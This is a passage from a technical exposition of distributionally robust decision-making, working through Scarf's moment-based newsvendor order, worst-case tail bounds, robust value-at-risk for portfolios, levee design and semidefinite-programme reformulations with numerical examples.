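A seller who knew that demand was normal would order 107.6 units and earn 484.10 on average. The robust order earns 483.96 under the same distribution, 0.14 less. The next table repeats the comparison for lower unit costs, with the selling price still at 10. Its last column shows how much the guarantee falls when a seller who knows only the mean and variance orders as if demand were normal.

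| Unit cost | Critical ratio | Robust order | Best order for normal demand | Profit lost by the robust order if demand is normal | Guarantee lost by the normal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 106.1 | 107.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 161.9 | 149.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 247.7 | 169.8 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 573.6 | 192.7 | 3.7 | 15.1 |

The orders differ widely at high ratios, but the robust order loses at most 0.7% of the profit in these cases because surplus stock costs so little. Scarf made a similar comparison with a normal approximation to the Poisson distribution. Das and colleagues report that the two orders were very close for critical ratios from 0.05 to 0.95, and that Scarf's rule gave larger orders at higher ratios. They also report that Gallego and Moon found no significant loss of profit under normal demand over a large range of ratios.

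These results depend on demand not being too variable. *The distribution-free newsboy problem with resalable returns* compares a version of the rule with the best orders for normal, lognormal and uniform demand. The rule performs well if the standard deviation is at most half the mean, and is far from optimal otherwise. Assuming normality is no safer when demand is highly variable, since it can lead to stock levels that are much too high or much too low, as Gallego, Katircioglu and Ramachandran (2003) show in *A Note on The Inventory Management of High Risk Items*.

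### When to order nothing

So far the adversary could choose negative demands. If demand cannot be negative, the lower point q − r is unavailable whenever

$$q<\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2}{2\mu},$$

which is 54.5 units for the seller. For smaller orders, the adversary puts the lower point at 0 and the upper point at u = (μ² + σ²)/μ, here 109. The probabilities are 0.083 and 0.917, and they stay the same for every order up to 54.5. The majorant is now

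$$z-q+q\Big(1-\frac zu\Big)^2,$$

which touches the loss at 0 and u and lies on or above it for all other non-negative demands.

Each of the first 54.5 units therefore sells with probability 0.917 in the worst case and brings in 9.17. If a unit costs more than that, the seller should order nothing. In general, the rule is to order nothing if

$$\frac pc<1+\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^2.$$

The two terms of the guarantee cancel at this point. A product that sells for twice its cost fails the test if the standard deviation of demand exceeds the mean.

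Du and colleagues observe that a seller whose price is more than twice the cost orders more as demand becomes more variable, until the order becomes zero. With a price of 10 and a cost of 4, the order rises from 100 units when demand is certain to 125 when the standard deviation reaches 122, then drops suddenly to zero.

The rule does worst at this jump. Suppose demand is exponential with mean 50, and so has a standard deviation of 50 too. At a price of 10 and a cost of 5, the best order is 35 units, which earns about 77. A seller who knows only the mean and variance orders at least 50 units if the cost is slightly below 5, which earns about 66, and orders nothing if the cost is slightly above 5. Das and colleagues report that Wang, Glynn and Ye found significant differences between the two orders in this region.

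### Adding the range

*Min-Max Stochastic Optimization with Applications to the Single-Period Inventory Control Problem* (Park, 2015) solves the problem when the seller also knows the lowest and highest possible demand. When demand can range from 40 to 200, there are three cases.

| Order | Lower demand | Upper demand |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 77.5 | 40, probability 0.2 | 115, probability 0.8 |
| 77.5 to 145.5 | q − r, as in Scarf's rule | q + r, as in Scarf's rule |
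| 145.5 to 200 | 91, probability 0.917 | 200, probability 0.083 |

For small orders, Scarf's lower point would be below 40, so the adversary moves it to 40. The variance then fixes the other point, which gives the slump distribution. All units from the 41st to the 77th sell with probability 0.8, so they are worth buying only if they cost less than 8 each. For large orders, Scarf's upper point would be above 200, so the adversary moves it to 200, and every unit beyond 145.5 sells with probability 0.083. The seller buys all of these units if the unit cost is below 0.83.

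The robust order is therefore 40 units at critical ratios below 0.2 and 200 units at ratios above about 0.917. Between these ratios, Scarf's formula still holds. At the seller's ratio of 0.6, the points 75.5 and 136.7 are well within the range, so the order stays at 106.1 units and the guarantee at 453. At a ratio of 0.95, the order rises from 161.9 to 200 units and the guarantee rises from 885 to 900. At 0.99, the order falls from 247.7 to 200 units and the guarantee rises from 960 to 980.

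### When the mean is uncertain

Suppose the seller trusts the standard deviation of 30 but knows only that the mean is between 88 and 112. For a fixed order, a lower mean reduces the worst-case profit, so the worst case has a mean of 88. The robust order is then 88 + 6.1, or about 94 units, and the guarantee falls from 453 to 381.

A seller who doubts both moments can use the Gelbrich set, which limits the combined error in the mean and standard deviation. With a radius of 12, the least favourable pair is a mean of 90.7 and a standard deviation of 37.6. The order is then about 98 units, and the guarantee is 360. The lower mean reduces the order, but the higher standard deviation increases it slightly.

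### What each fact is worth

The variance does not show whether demand is more likely to surge or to collapse. Kuhn and colleagues mention an extension by Natarajan, Sim and Uichanco that adds the semivariance, which measures the spread on one side of the mean. In the rush distribution, demand above the mean contributes 0.2 × 60² = 720 to the variance of 900, and demand below it contributes 180. If the seller knows this split, a parabola again gives the worst case. For an order t units below the mean, expected unsold stock is at most 180/(4t), and the guarantee is

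$$6(100-t)-10\cdot\frac{180}{4t}.$$

The best choice is t = 8.7, for an order of 91.3 units and a guarantee of 496.

The next table compares the guarantees from different sets of facts at a cost of 4.

| Facts | Robust order | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 40 | 240 |
| Range and mean | 40 | 240 |
| Mean and variance, with or without the range | 106.1 | 453 |
| Range, mean and mean absolute deviation | 100 | 480 |
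| Range, mean, variance and mean absolute deviation | 100 | 480 |
| Mean, and variance split 720 above and 180 below the mean | 91.3 | 496 |
| Standard deviation 30, mean between 88 and 112 | 94.1 | 381 |
| Range, mean absolute deviation 24, mean between 88 and 112 | 88 | 408 |

At this cost, knowing the mean absolute deviation is worth more than knowing the variance. The mean absolute deviation fixes the expected unmet demand for an order of 100 at 12, while the variance only limits it to at most 15. But if stock costs 1, a seller who knows the variance orders 140 units and guarantees 810, while one who knows the range and the mean absolute deviation guarantees 800. An uncertain mean costs the seller about 72 in either case, so an accurate mean may be worth more than a second measure of spread.

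### Sellers who dislike variable profit

Scarf's seller cares only about expected profit. Du and colleagues consider one who subtracts λ times the standard deviation of profit, and then chooses the order with the best worst case. Their formula is almost as simple as Scarf's:

$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma(2\eta-1)}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+4\eta(1-\eta)}}.$$

With λ = 0.5, the seller's order falls from 106.1 to 105.5. If λ is above about 1.9, the seller orders nothing.

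When stock is expensive, the formula leads a seller who dislikes variable profit to order more. At a cost of 7, Scarf's rule gives an order of 86.9 units, and λ = 0.5 raises it to 88.5. This is surprising because, under any fixed distribution, a larger order makes profit at least as variable. But the adversary responds to both the order and λ, so intuitions from a known distribution are unreliable. Du and colleagues advise care in applying such worst-case results to a specific distribution.

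### The two-point objection

In this example's worst case, demand is always either 75.5 or 136.7, unlike demand for a real product. Wang, Glynn and Ye object that the worst-case distribution is "often unrealistic", and cite Scarf's two-point distribution as the example. They worry, in a remark Das and colleagues quote, that a decision might protect against extreme cases and do badly in more likely ones. They think this weakness is inherent in the model.

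One reply is that the seller uses the order, not the distribution. The same order may be best under a more believable distribution, and here such a distribution exists. Under any distribution, expected unmet demand falls as the order grows, at a rate equal to the probability that demand exceeds the order. Scarf's bound is also a decreasing convex function of the order, and it approaches zero for large orders. Shapiro and Kleywegt observed in 2002 that a function of this kind must be the expected unmet demand of some single distribution. Differentiating Scarf's bound gives it:

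$$\Pr(D^*>w)=\frac12\left(1-\frac{w-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+(w-\mu)^2}}\right).$$

This is the Student's t distribution from the first section, under which Scarf's order is best at every price and cost. It has two degrees of freedom, is centred on μ and has scale σ/√2, which is about 21 for the seller. If demand cannot be negative, the distribution is censored so that every value below 54.5 becomes 0.

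D* has infinite variance, so it lies outside the ambiguity set, but a known range for demand brings its variance closer to the seller's original value. In Park's version, the seller's D* has probability 0.2 at 40 and 0.083 at 200, and follows the Student curve between 77.5 and 145.5. Its standard deviation is about 42, still above the seller's original 30. Anyone with a few years of sales records could judge whether demand resembles this distribution.

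The heavy tail also explains the large orders at high critical ratios. Under D*, demand exceeds 247.7 with probability 0.01, compared with about 4 in 10 million under the normal distribution. Whether such a tail is believable depends on the product. Das and colleagues cite a study of 626 products at a North American retailer, in which normal and exponential distributions fitted poorly and a power law fitted reasonably well. In a power law, the probability that demand exceeds a large value w is roughly proportional to w raised to the power −α, where α is the tail index. They also cite estimates of about 1.2 for the tail index of book sales on Amazon. These estimates describe how sales differ between titles, so they are more relevant to a new book than to a product with a steady sales record.

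The concern about more likely cases is partly justified. Under normal demand, the robust order costs the seller almost nothing, as shown above. But with exponential demand near the point where the rule stops ordering, it can cost the seller the whole profit.

Changing the seller's objective can also remove the two-point worst case. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) studies risk-averse sellers who use a distortion function to adjust probabilities, giving bad outcomes extra weight. The worst-case distribution then has a single point above the order quantity but can spread the remaining probability continuously over low demands. This looks more like real demand, but the seller must choose a distortion function.

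### Other moments and heavier tails

If the tail index is below 2, as in the Amazon estimates, demand has no finite variance and Scarf's rule cannot be applied. Das and colleagues therefore replace the expected square with the expected value m_α of Z^α, for any α above 1. Choosing α below 2 allows heavier tails than Scarf's set does, while choosing α above 2 requires lighter ones.

The best order generally has no formula, because the touching points solve equations that may not be solvable in radicals. For rational α, solving a semidefinite programme gives the best order. The paper also proves three general results.

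- For every α, the seller orders nothing if the critical ratio is below 1 − (μ^α/m_α)^{1/(α−1)}. For α = 2 this is Scarf's condition.
- For large orders, the worst-case unmet demand is close to a constant divided by q^{α−1}. In Scarf's case it is about σ²/(4q).
- The robust order is also best under one fixed distribution, whose tail behaves like a power law with index α. Its α-th moment is infinite, just as the variance of D* is.

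The choice of α matters most at very high critical ratios. In one experiment, true demand was lognormal with a mean and standard deviation of 50, and the critical ratio was 0.99998. The best order was 1,080 units. The robust order was 1,390 with the fifth moment and 1,913 with the eighth, while Scarf's formula gives about 5,640. At a ratio of 0.99999998, the best order was 3,418, and the eighth moment gave a better order (4,292) than the fifth (4,415). A seller would struggle to use such high moments in practice, since a single typing error was enough to ruin an estimate of the third moment.

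*Distribution-free expectation operators for robust pricing and stocking with heavy-tailed demand* (2024) examines moments of order between 1 and 2. Allowing heavier tails always raises the worst-case cost but does not necessarily reduce the best order quantity.

### Contaminated demand

Das and colleagues also tested what happens if the seller's assumed distribution is slightly wrong. They started with exponential, lognormal and Pareto demand, each with a mean and standard deviation of 50, and mixed in a share λ of the heavy-tailed distribution for which the robust order is best. The smallest λ at which the robust order outperforms the best order for the original distribution fell rapidly towards zero as the critical ratio rose from 0.97 to 0.99998.

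The same test applies to the original seller, without a range. Under D*, expected unmet demand equals Scarf's bound at every order quantity, so the profit a seller loses by ordering for normal demand equals the lost guarantee in the earlier table. At a ratio of 0.6, the robust order earns 0.14 less than the normal order if demand is normal and 0.17 more if demand follows D*. It therefore earns more on average when D* makes up more than 0.14/(0.14 + 0.17), or about 45%, of the mix.

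| Critical ratio | Break-even share of heavy-tailed demand |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 62% |
| 0.99 | 46% |
| 0.999 | 20% |

On these figures, a seller who is fairly confident that demand is normal has little reason to use the robust order at moderate ratios, though the choice makes little difference there. The case for the robust order is stronger when running out costs much more than holding surplus stock. Even then, the test is biased towards the robust order, because the contaminating distribution is the one for which that order is optimal. Contamination with a lighter tail would raise the break-even share.

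## Limits on the chance of a bad outcome

A seller who maximises expected profit can accept an occasional bad day, but a pension fund that must keep its value above a legal minimum, or a town behind a levee, cares more about rare and severe losses. Knowing the moments also lets us put limits on the probability and average size of such losses.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

The *value-at-risk* of a loss at tail probability β is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most β. The *conditional value-at-risk* is the average loss in the worst fraction β of cases. Suppose a loss is 0 with probability 0.9, 100 with probability 0.06 and 1,000 with probability 0.04. At a tail probability of 5%, the value-at-risk is 100. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% with a loss of 1,000 and 1% with a loss of 100, so the conditional value-at-risk is 820. If the largest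 loss were 10,000 instead, the value-at-risk would still be 100, but the conditional value-at-risk would be 8,020.

Rockafellar and Uryasev express the conditional measure for a loss L as a minimum of expected values:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\min_{\tau}\ \Big\{\tau+\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}\max(L-\tau,0)\Big\}.$$

In the example, τ = 100 gives 100 + 36/0.05 = 820.

A *chance constraint* requires the loss to stay within a limit with probability at least 1 − β. This is the same as requiring the value-at-risk to be at most that limit.

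### The one-sided Chebyshev bound

How likely is demand to reach a threshold k standard deviations above its mean? As in Markov's problem, the loss is 1 if demand reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The seller now knows the variance too, so the majorant can be a parabola:

$$g(z)=\left(\frac{1+k\,(z-\mu)/\sigma}{1+k^2}\right)^2.$$

This function is never negative. It equals 1 at the threshold and rises beyond it, so it is a majorant. The standardised demand (Z − μ)/σ has mean 0 and expected square 1, so the expected value of g is (1 + k²)/(1 + k²)². Hence

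$$\Pr(Z\ge\mu+k\sigma)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1+k^2}\qquad(k>0).$$

This is the one-sided Chebyshev bound, also called Cantelli's inequality. The parabola touches the loss at the threshold, μ + kσ, and at μ − σ/k. The worst-case distribution puts probability 1/(1 + k²) on the threshold and the rest on the lower point.

For a demand of 160, k is 2 and the bound is 0.2. The worst case is the rush distribution, in which demand is 160 with probability 0.2 and 85 otherwise. Under a normal distribution, the probability that demand reaches 160 would be 0.023. For a demand of 250, the bound is 1/26, or about 0.04, compared with 0.4 when the seller knew only that demand was non-negative with a mean of 100.

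Suppose the seller wants enough stock to meet all demand with probability at least 95%. The bound falls to 0.05 when k = √19 ≈ 4.36, which means stocking 231 units. A seller who assumed normally distributed demand would stock 149. If demand can never exceed 200, then 200 units are enough, but a smaller stock would not guarantee the 95% target, because demand could equal 200 with probability 0.083, which is more than the allowed 0.05.

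### Several uncertain quantities

In 1960 Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin extended the bound to a vector Z with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. If the set C of bad outcomes is closed and convex, then the largest possible probability of a bad outcome is

$$\max_{P}\ \Pr(Z\in C)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta^2},\qquad \Delta^2=\min_{z\in C}\,(z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

Here Δ is the distance from the mean to the bad set, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlation. If the mean is in the bad set, the bound is 1, though there may be no distribution that attains it.

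To prove the bound, Kuhn and colleagues rescale the quantities so that the mean is 0 and the covariance matrix is the identity. Let z₀ be the point of C closest to the mean. Because C is convex, it lies on or beyond the plane through z₀ perpendicular to the line from the mean to z₀. The majorant is Cantelli's parabola along that line and is constant in directions perpendicular to it. It is therefore at least 1 throughout C, so the size and shape of C beyond z₀ do not affect the bound.

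Suppose the demands for two products are uncorrelated, and each has the seller's mean and standard deviation. The bad outcome is that both demands reach 160. At the nearest bad point, each demand is two standard deviations above its mean, so Δ² = 8 and the bound is 1/9. The following distribution attains it.

| Demand for A | Demand for B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 160 | 1/9 |
| 115 | 70 | 4/9 |
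| 70 | 115 | 4/9 |

The bound is the same for the much larger set in which total demand reaches 320, because that set has the same nearest point. If the demands were independent, and not just uncorrelated, the probability that both reach 160 would be at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

### Reducing a portfolio to one dimension

An investor's loss is often a weighted sum θᵀZ of many uncertain quantities, with mean θᵀμ and variance θᵀΣθ. The investor could consider every one-dimensional distribution with that mean and variance instead of working with joint distributions of Z, but some of those one-dimensional distributions might not come from any joint distribution with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ.

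In fact they all do, by a result that Kuhn and colleagues credit to Popescu (2007). Take any random loss L with the right mean and variance, and an independent vector M with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, for example a normal one. Then define

$$Z=M+\frac{\Sigma\theta}{\theta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\theta}\,\big(L-\theta^{\mathsf T}M\big).$$

The second term replaces the loss from M with L and spreads the change over the quantities in proportion to their covariances with the loss. Multiplying by θᵀ gives θᵀZ = L. The mean of Z is μ, because L and θᵀM have the same mean. The covariance matrix is still Σ, because the part of M uncorrelated with its loss is unchanged and L has the same variance as the loss it replaces. Yu and co-authors (2009) generalised the result to several weighted sums at once and to families of distributions with a given shape, such as symmetric ones.

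A portfolio of 500 shares is therefore no harder to analyse than a single quantity, once the means and covariances are known. The result assumes that the quantities can take any real value. But a share cannot lose more than its whole price, so the one-dimensional worst case may be impossible for an actual portfolio. The result then gives only an upper bound.

### The worst-case value-at-risk

For a loss with mean m and standard deviation s, the worst-case value-at-risk is the level at which Cantelli's bound equals β. Solving 1/(1 + k²) = β for k gives

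$$m+\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}\;s.$$

The worst-case conditional value-at-risk is the same number. It cannot be smaller, because the average loss in the worst cases is never below the value-at-risk. To see that it cannot be larger, take a loss with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scarf's bound limits the expected value in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, so the conditional measure is at most

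$$\min_\tau\ \Big\{\tau+\frac{1}{2\beta}\big(\sqrt{1+\tau^2}-\tau\big)\Big\}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}.$$

The minimum is at τ = (1 − 2β)/(2√(β(1 − β))). The two measures differ under a normal distribution, but they agree here because the worst-case distribution puts the whole tail on one point, so the average loss in the tail equals the loss at its edge.

| Tail probability | Worst-case factor, both measures | Normal value-at-risk | Normal conditional value-at-risk |
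|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 5% | 4.36 | 1.645 | 2.06 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

The equality is useful because conditional value-at-risk is convex and easier to optimise. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information*, proved that it holds for every loss that is concave or quadratic in the uncertain quantities. It can fail for a convex, piecewise linear loss. Suppose the seller holds 250 units, demand has no upper limit, and the loss is the number of units short. The probability of a shortage is at most 1/26, so the loss's value-at-risk at 5% is zero under every distribution. But Scarf's bound allows an expected shortage of 1.5 units, which makes the worst-case conditional value-at-risk about 30 units. The seller can avoid the discrepancy by using demand minus 250 as the loss, which is linear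 and is positive whenever there is a shortage.

### Portfolios and cone constraints

Suppose the loss must not exceed b with probability at least 1 − β, under every distribution with the known means and covariances. By the formula above, this is the same as

$$\theta^{\mathsf T}\mu+\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}\,\sqrt{\theta^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\theta}\ \le\ b.$$

This is a second-order cone constraint, which requires the length of a vector to be at most a linear function of the decision. Such constraints are convex, and standard software handles thousands of them. A known distribution can be harder to work with, since it is NP-hard even to compute the probability that a weighted sum of uniformly distributed quantities is negative.

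In *Worst-Case Value-At-Risk and Robust Portfolio Optimization* (2003), El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry derived the formula for investors. Lanckriet and co-authors had found it two years earlier for a classifier, the minimax probability machine. In *On Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Linear Programs* (2006), Calafiore and El Ghaoui showed that a known radial distribution, such as the normal, also leads to a cone constraint, but with a different factor.

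An investor has 100 to divide between a bond fund and a share fund. The bond fund has a mean return of 3% and a standard deviation of 5%. The share fund has a mean return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and the two returns are uncorrelated. The table gives the loss at a tail probability of 5%.

| Amount in shares | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Worst-case value-at-risk | Value-at-risk if returns are normal |
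|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 18.8 | 5.2 |
| 7.2 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 17.8 | 4.6 |
| 28.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 25.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 79.2 | 24.9 |

An investor who tolerates a 5% chance of losing more than 25 can put at most 28.7 in shares if the loss limit must hold for every distribution with these moments. If the investor assumes normal returns, everything can go in shares. The robust choice lowers the expected gain by 3.6. Worst-case value-at-risk is lowest with 7.2 in shares.

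Whether the robust limit is worthwhile depends on how believable the worst case is. For the portfolio with 28.7 in shares, the worst case is a loss of 25 with probability 5% and a gain of 6 otherwise. In Popescu's construction, the bad year has an average return of −66% on shares and −8.5% on bonds. The robust limit suits an investor who thinks one year in twenty could look like this. Others can use a smaller factor, for instance by assuming that the distribution has a single peak.

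Errors in the moments raise the limit further. For a Gelbrich set of radius r, Kuhn and colleagues show that the worst-case value-at-risk increases by

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt\beta}\,\|\theta\|.$$

With a radius of one percentage point, the increase for the same portfolio is 3.4, which brings the total to 28.4. The length of θ is smallest when the investor holds equal amounts of every asset, so doubt about the moments favours spreading the money more evenly.

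### Several limits at once

A seller of two products may require that, with probability at least 95%, both demands stay within their stocks. The bad set for this joint requirement contains every outcome in which at least one demand exceeds its stock. This set is L-shaped and therefore not convex, so Marshall and Olkin's bound does not apply.

The usual remedy is Bonferroni's inequality, which bounds the probability that at least one limit fails by the sum of the separate probabilities. The seller can allow each product a 2.5% chance of running out. If demand has no upper limit, this raises the factor from 4.36 to √39 ≈ 6.24 and the stock of each product from 231 to 287 units. The larger stock is exactly what is needed if the demands have a correlation of about −0.026, because in the worst case the two shortages then never coincide. But if both demands are always equal, 231 units of each would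 be enough. With ten products whose demands are always equal, 231 units of each would still be enough, but an equal split would require 523.

Xie and co-authors study how to choose the split instead of making it equal. For moment sets and yes-or-no decisions, the resulting problem has cone constraints and integer variables.

Another approach treats the largest violation of any limit as a single loss and requires its worst-case conditional value-at-risk to be at most zero. This requirement may be too strict, because the two measures can differ when the loss is a maximum of linear functions, as it is here. Zymler and colleagues make it less strict by multiplying each violation by a positive number before taking the largest, which changes the conditional value-at-risk but not whether any limit fails. With fixed multipliers, a semidefinite programme computes the worst case. With the best multipliers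 the method is essentially exact, but finding them together with the decision is harder, so Zymler and colleagues adjust them step by step by solving a sequence of convex problems. In a reservoir control problem, the method performed better than Bonferroni's method and a later refinement.

Madani, Lisser and Toffano (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization*, study problems in signal processing and assume that the dependence between limits follows a Gumbel–Hougaard copula, a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one. If two equally important limits must hold together with probability 95%, each may fail with probability 2.5% under independence and 3.6% under a copula with moderately strong dependence (parameter 2). The higher allowance reduces the factor from 6.2 to 5.2. But means and covariances give no evidence for a particular copula,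 so the guarantee depends on information the decision-maker may not have.

### When the objective weights quantiles

Some rules attach special importance to certain quantiles of the uncertain quantity itself. A flood standard may refer to the flow that a river exceeds in one year out of a hundred, while damage depends on the flow in a nonlinear way. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Worst-Case Distributions*, study objectives of the form

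$$\int_0^1 U\big(q(u)\big)\,w(u)\,du,$$

where q(u) is the u-quantile of the quantity, U converts its value into a loss, and w is a non-negative weight that averages 1. They call this a *distorted utility*. If w is always 1, it is an expected loss. If U leaves the quantity unchanged and w is 1/β on the top share β of quantiles and zero elsewhere, it is the conditional value-at-risk.

The majorant method requires an objective that is linear in the distribution, so that the value of a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of their values. Quantiles lack this property. Value-at-risk is 0 if demand is always 0 and 100 if demand is always 100, but for an equal mixture of the two it is 100, not 50, at any tail probability below 50%. The earlier results avoided this problem by rewriting both measures in terms of expectations or probabilities. No such rewriting is available for a general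 U and w, and ordinary moment duality fails.

Li and colleagues therefore search over quantile functions. The moments are simple integrals of q and q², and q must never decrease. At a worst case,

$$w(u)\,\xi(u)=\lambda_1+2\lambda_2\,q(u)+r(u),$$

where ξ(u) is the slope of U at q(u), and λ₁ and λ₂ are multipliers for the two moments. The correction r keeps q from decreasing. Its integral from 0 to u is never negative, ends at zero, and can be positive only where q is flat.

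If the slope is known and λ₂ is positive, this condition gives a two-step procedure. The first step is to replace wξ with the closest function that never decreases, by averaging neighbouring values that are out of order. The second is to shift and stretch the result until it has the right mean and standard deviation.

Suppose the seller wants to know how high average demand can be over the middle 60% of quantiles. The weight is 0 up to the 20% quantile, 5/3 from there to the 80% quantile, and 0 above. Because the weight must not decrease, the last two pieces are replaced by their average over the top 80% of quantiles, which is 5/4. The new weight has mean 1 and standard deviation 1/2. After rescaling, demand is two standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.2 and half a standard deviation above it with probability 0.8. This is the slump distribution, with demands of 40 and 115,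 so the highest possible average over the middle 60% is 115.

For a general U, the slope depends on the unknown q, and the condition is necessary but not sufficient. For convex piecewise-linear losses, Li and colleagues can still find the global worst case under a mild assumption. Because a quantile function never decreases, it crosses each kink at most once, so they search over the levels at which it crosses and apply the recipe to each choice of levels.

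One application is to products whose demands all depend on the same shock. Suppose the original seller, with a unit cost of 4, wants the highest guaranteed average profit over the quarter of cases with the lowest demand. If only the mean and variance are known, the best order is 71 units, which guarantees 172. For a second product with the same demand and a unit cost of 1, the best order is 80 units, which guarantees 399. The two guarantees add up to about 570. Optimising the orders jointly gives 54 and 95 units and raises the guarantee to 623, even though the two demands are perfectly correlated. The joint guarantee is higher because the products have different critical ratios, so no single distribution is the worst for both.

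Li and colleagues also examine levees in the United States, where the design standard is the flood with a 1% chance each year. Federal practice is to fit a log-Pearson type III distribution to the logarithm of each year's peak flow and take its 99% quantile. If only the mean and variance of the logarithm are known, the worst-case quantile is 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. Across 375 river gauges, the median ratio of this worst-case flow to the fitted flow was 32.9. Assuming that the distribution has a single peak reduced the ratio to 6.9. Adding the skewness made no difference, because a tiny probability far out in the tail can produce any skewness.

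These ratios measure how much the estimate depends on the assumed family of distributions, which is a great deal when the data cover far fewer than a hundred years. They do not mean that the official floods are too low. Because a levee built for 33 times the official flow would be impractical, Li and colleagues also calculate a design that weighs construction cost against expected overtopping and a penalty for missing the 1% standard, assuming a single peak. For the Grand River at Lansing, Michigan, the design flow is 2.80 times the official one without the penalty and 4.65 times with a moderate penalty, compared with 6.94 times if the levee must meet the standard in the worst case.

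## Computing the decision with many uncertain quantities

The formulas in the last three sections depend on some simplification, such as a single uncertain quantity or a worst case that all decisions share. Most practical problems lack these simplifications, so a computer has to find the decision. The usual approach starts from the dual problem and chooses the decision and its majorant together. The resulting problem has few unknowns but one constraint for every point of the support, so the main task is to replace these infinitely many constraints with a finite number.

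### Turning the constraints into matrices

Suppose the decision-maker knows the mean μ and the second-moment matrix M of several quantities that can take any real values. Let the loss be the largest of J linear pieces,

$$\ell(x,z)=\max_{j=1,\dots,J}\ \big\{a_j(x)^{\mathsf T}z+b_j(x)\big\},$$

where each a_j and b_j is a linear function of the decision plus a constant. The majorant is now a quadratic, λ₀ + λᵀz + zᵀΛz, with a symmetric matrix Λ. It lies on or above the loss exactly when it lies on or above each piece, and its distance above piece j is

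$$\begin{pmatrix}z\\1\end{pmatrix}^{\mathsf T}
\begin{pmatrix}\Lambda&\tfrac12(\lambda-a_j)\\ \tfrac12(\lambda-a_j)^{\mathsf T}&\lambda_0-b_j\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}z\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the matrix is positive semidefinite, this distance is never negative. The converse also holds. Multiplying the vector (z, 1) by any number t multiplies the expression by t², so the expression is non-negative for every vector whose last entry is not zero, and by continuity for the remaining vectors too. One matrix condition therefore replaces infinitely many constraints, and the whole problem becomes

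$$\min_{x\in X,\,\lambda_0,\lambda,\Lambda}\ \lambda_0+\lambda^{\mathsf T}\mu+\operatorname{Tr}(\Lambda M)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\begin{pmatrix}\Lambda&\tfrac12(\lambda-a_j(x))\\ \tfrac12(\lambda-a_j(x))^{\mathsf T}&\lambda_0-b_j(x)\end{pmatrix}\succeq0\ \text{ for every } j.$$

Every matrix entry is linear in the unknowns, so this is a semidefinite programme if the set X is simple enough. Kuhn and colleagues derive a more general version in which the pieces can be quadratic functions of z, including nonconvex ones.

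### Two products with opposite demands

Suppose the seller stocks two products, each with the original price, cost, mean and standard deviation. Their demands have a correlation of −0.8, as might happen with umbrellas and sunglasses. Total unmet demand is the largest of four pieces: 0, z₁ − q₁, z₂ − q₂ and the sum of the last two.

The best order is 108.8 units of each product. Writing y₁ and y₂ for the two demands minus 100, the best majorant of total unmet demand is

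$$7.59+0.4\,(y_1+y_2)+0.0092\,(y_1^2+y_2^2)+0.0027\,y_1y_2.$$

The matrices for the cases where neither product runs out, only the first does, and both do are, after rounding,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.0092&0.0013&0.2\\0.0013&0.0092&0.2\\0.2&0.2&7.59\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}0.0092&0.0013&-0.3\\0.0013&0.0092&0.2\\-0.3&0.2&16.38\end{pmatrix},\quad
\begin{pmatrix}0.0092&0.0013&-0.3\\0.0013&0.0092&-0.3\\-0.3&-0.3&25.18\end{pmatrix}.$$

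The matrix for the remaining case is the middle one with the products swapped.

These matrices also show where the worst-case distribution puts its probability. Before rounding, the left matrix maps the vector (−19.0, −19.0, 1) to zero, so the majorant touches the loss where both demands are 81. The middle matrix maps (36.6, −27.1, 1) to zero, so they also touch where the demands are 136.6 and 72.9. The right matrix has only positive eigenvalues, so in the worst case the two products never run out together. The moments then determine the probability of each point.

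| Demand for A | Demand for B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 136.6 | 72.9 | 0.4 |
| 72.9 | 136.6 | 0.4 |
| 81.0 | 81.0 | 0.2 |

Under this distribution, expected unmet demand is 22.2 units, which equals the majorant's expected value, so no distribution with these moments gives a higher expected unmet demand. The guarantee is about 907.5.

Two separate applications of Scarf's rule would guarantee 906, so knowing the correlation raises the guarantee by only 1.5. Knowing the correlation would not raise the guarantee here if it were above −2/3, because some joint distribution with that correlation gives each product its own worst case. If the correlation were −1, total demand would always be 200, and the seller would order 116.8 units of each product and guarantee 932.

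The number of pieces doubles with each added product, so 20 products would need more than a million matrices. A method that needs less computation bounds each product's unmet demand from above with its own quadratic, then adds the quadratics. The sum is still a majorant, so the guarantee holds, and 20 products need only 40 matrices. In the two-product example, this method guarantees 906, which is almost as good as the guarantee from using all the pieces.

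### Bounded supports and uncertain moments

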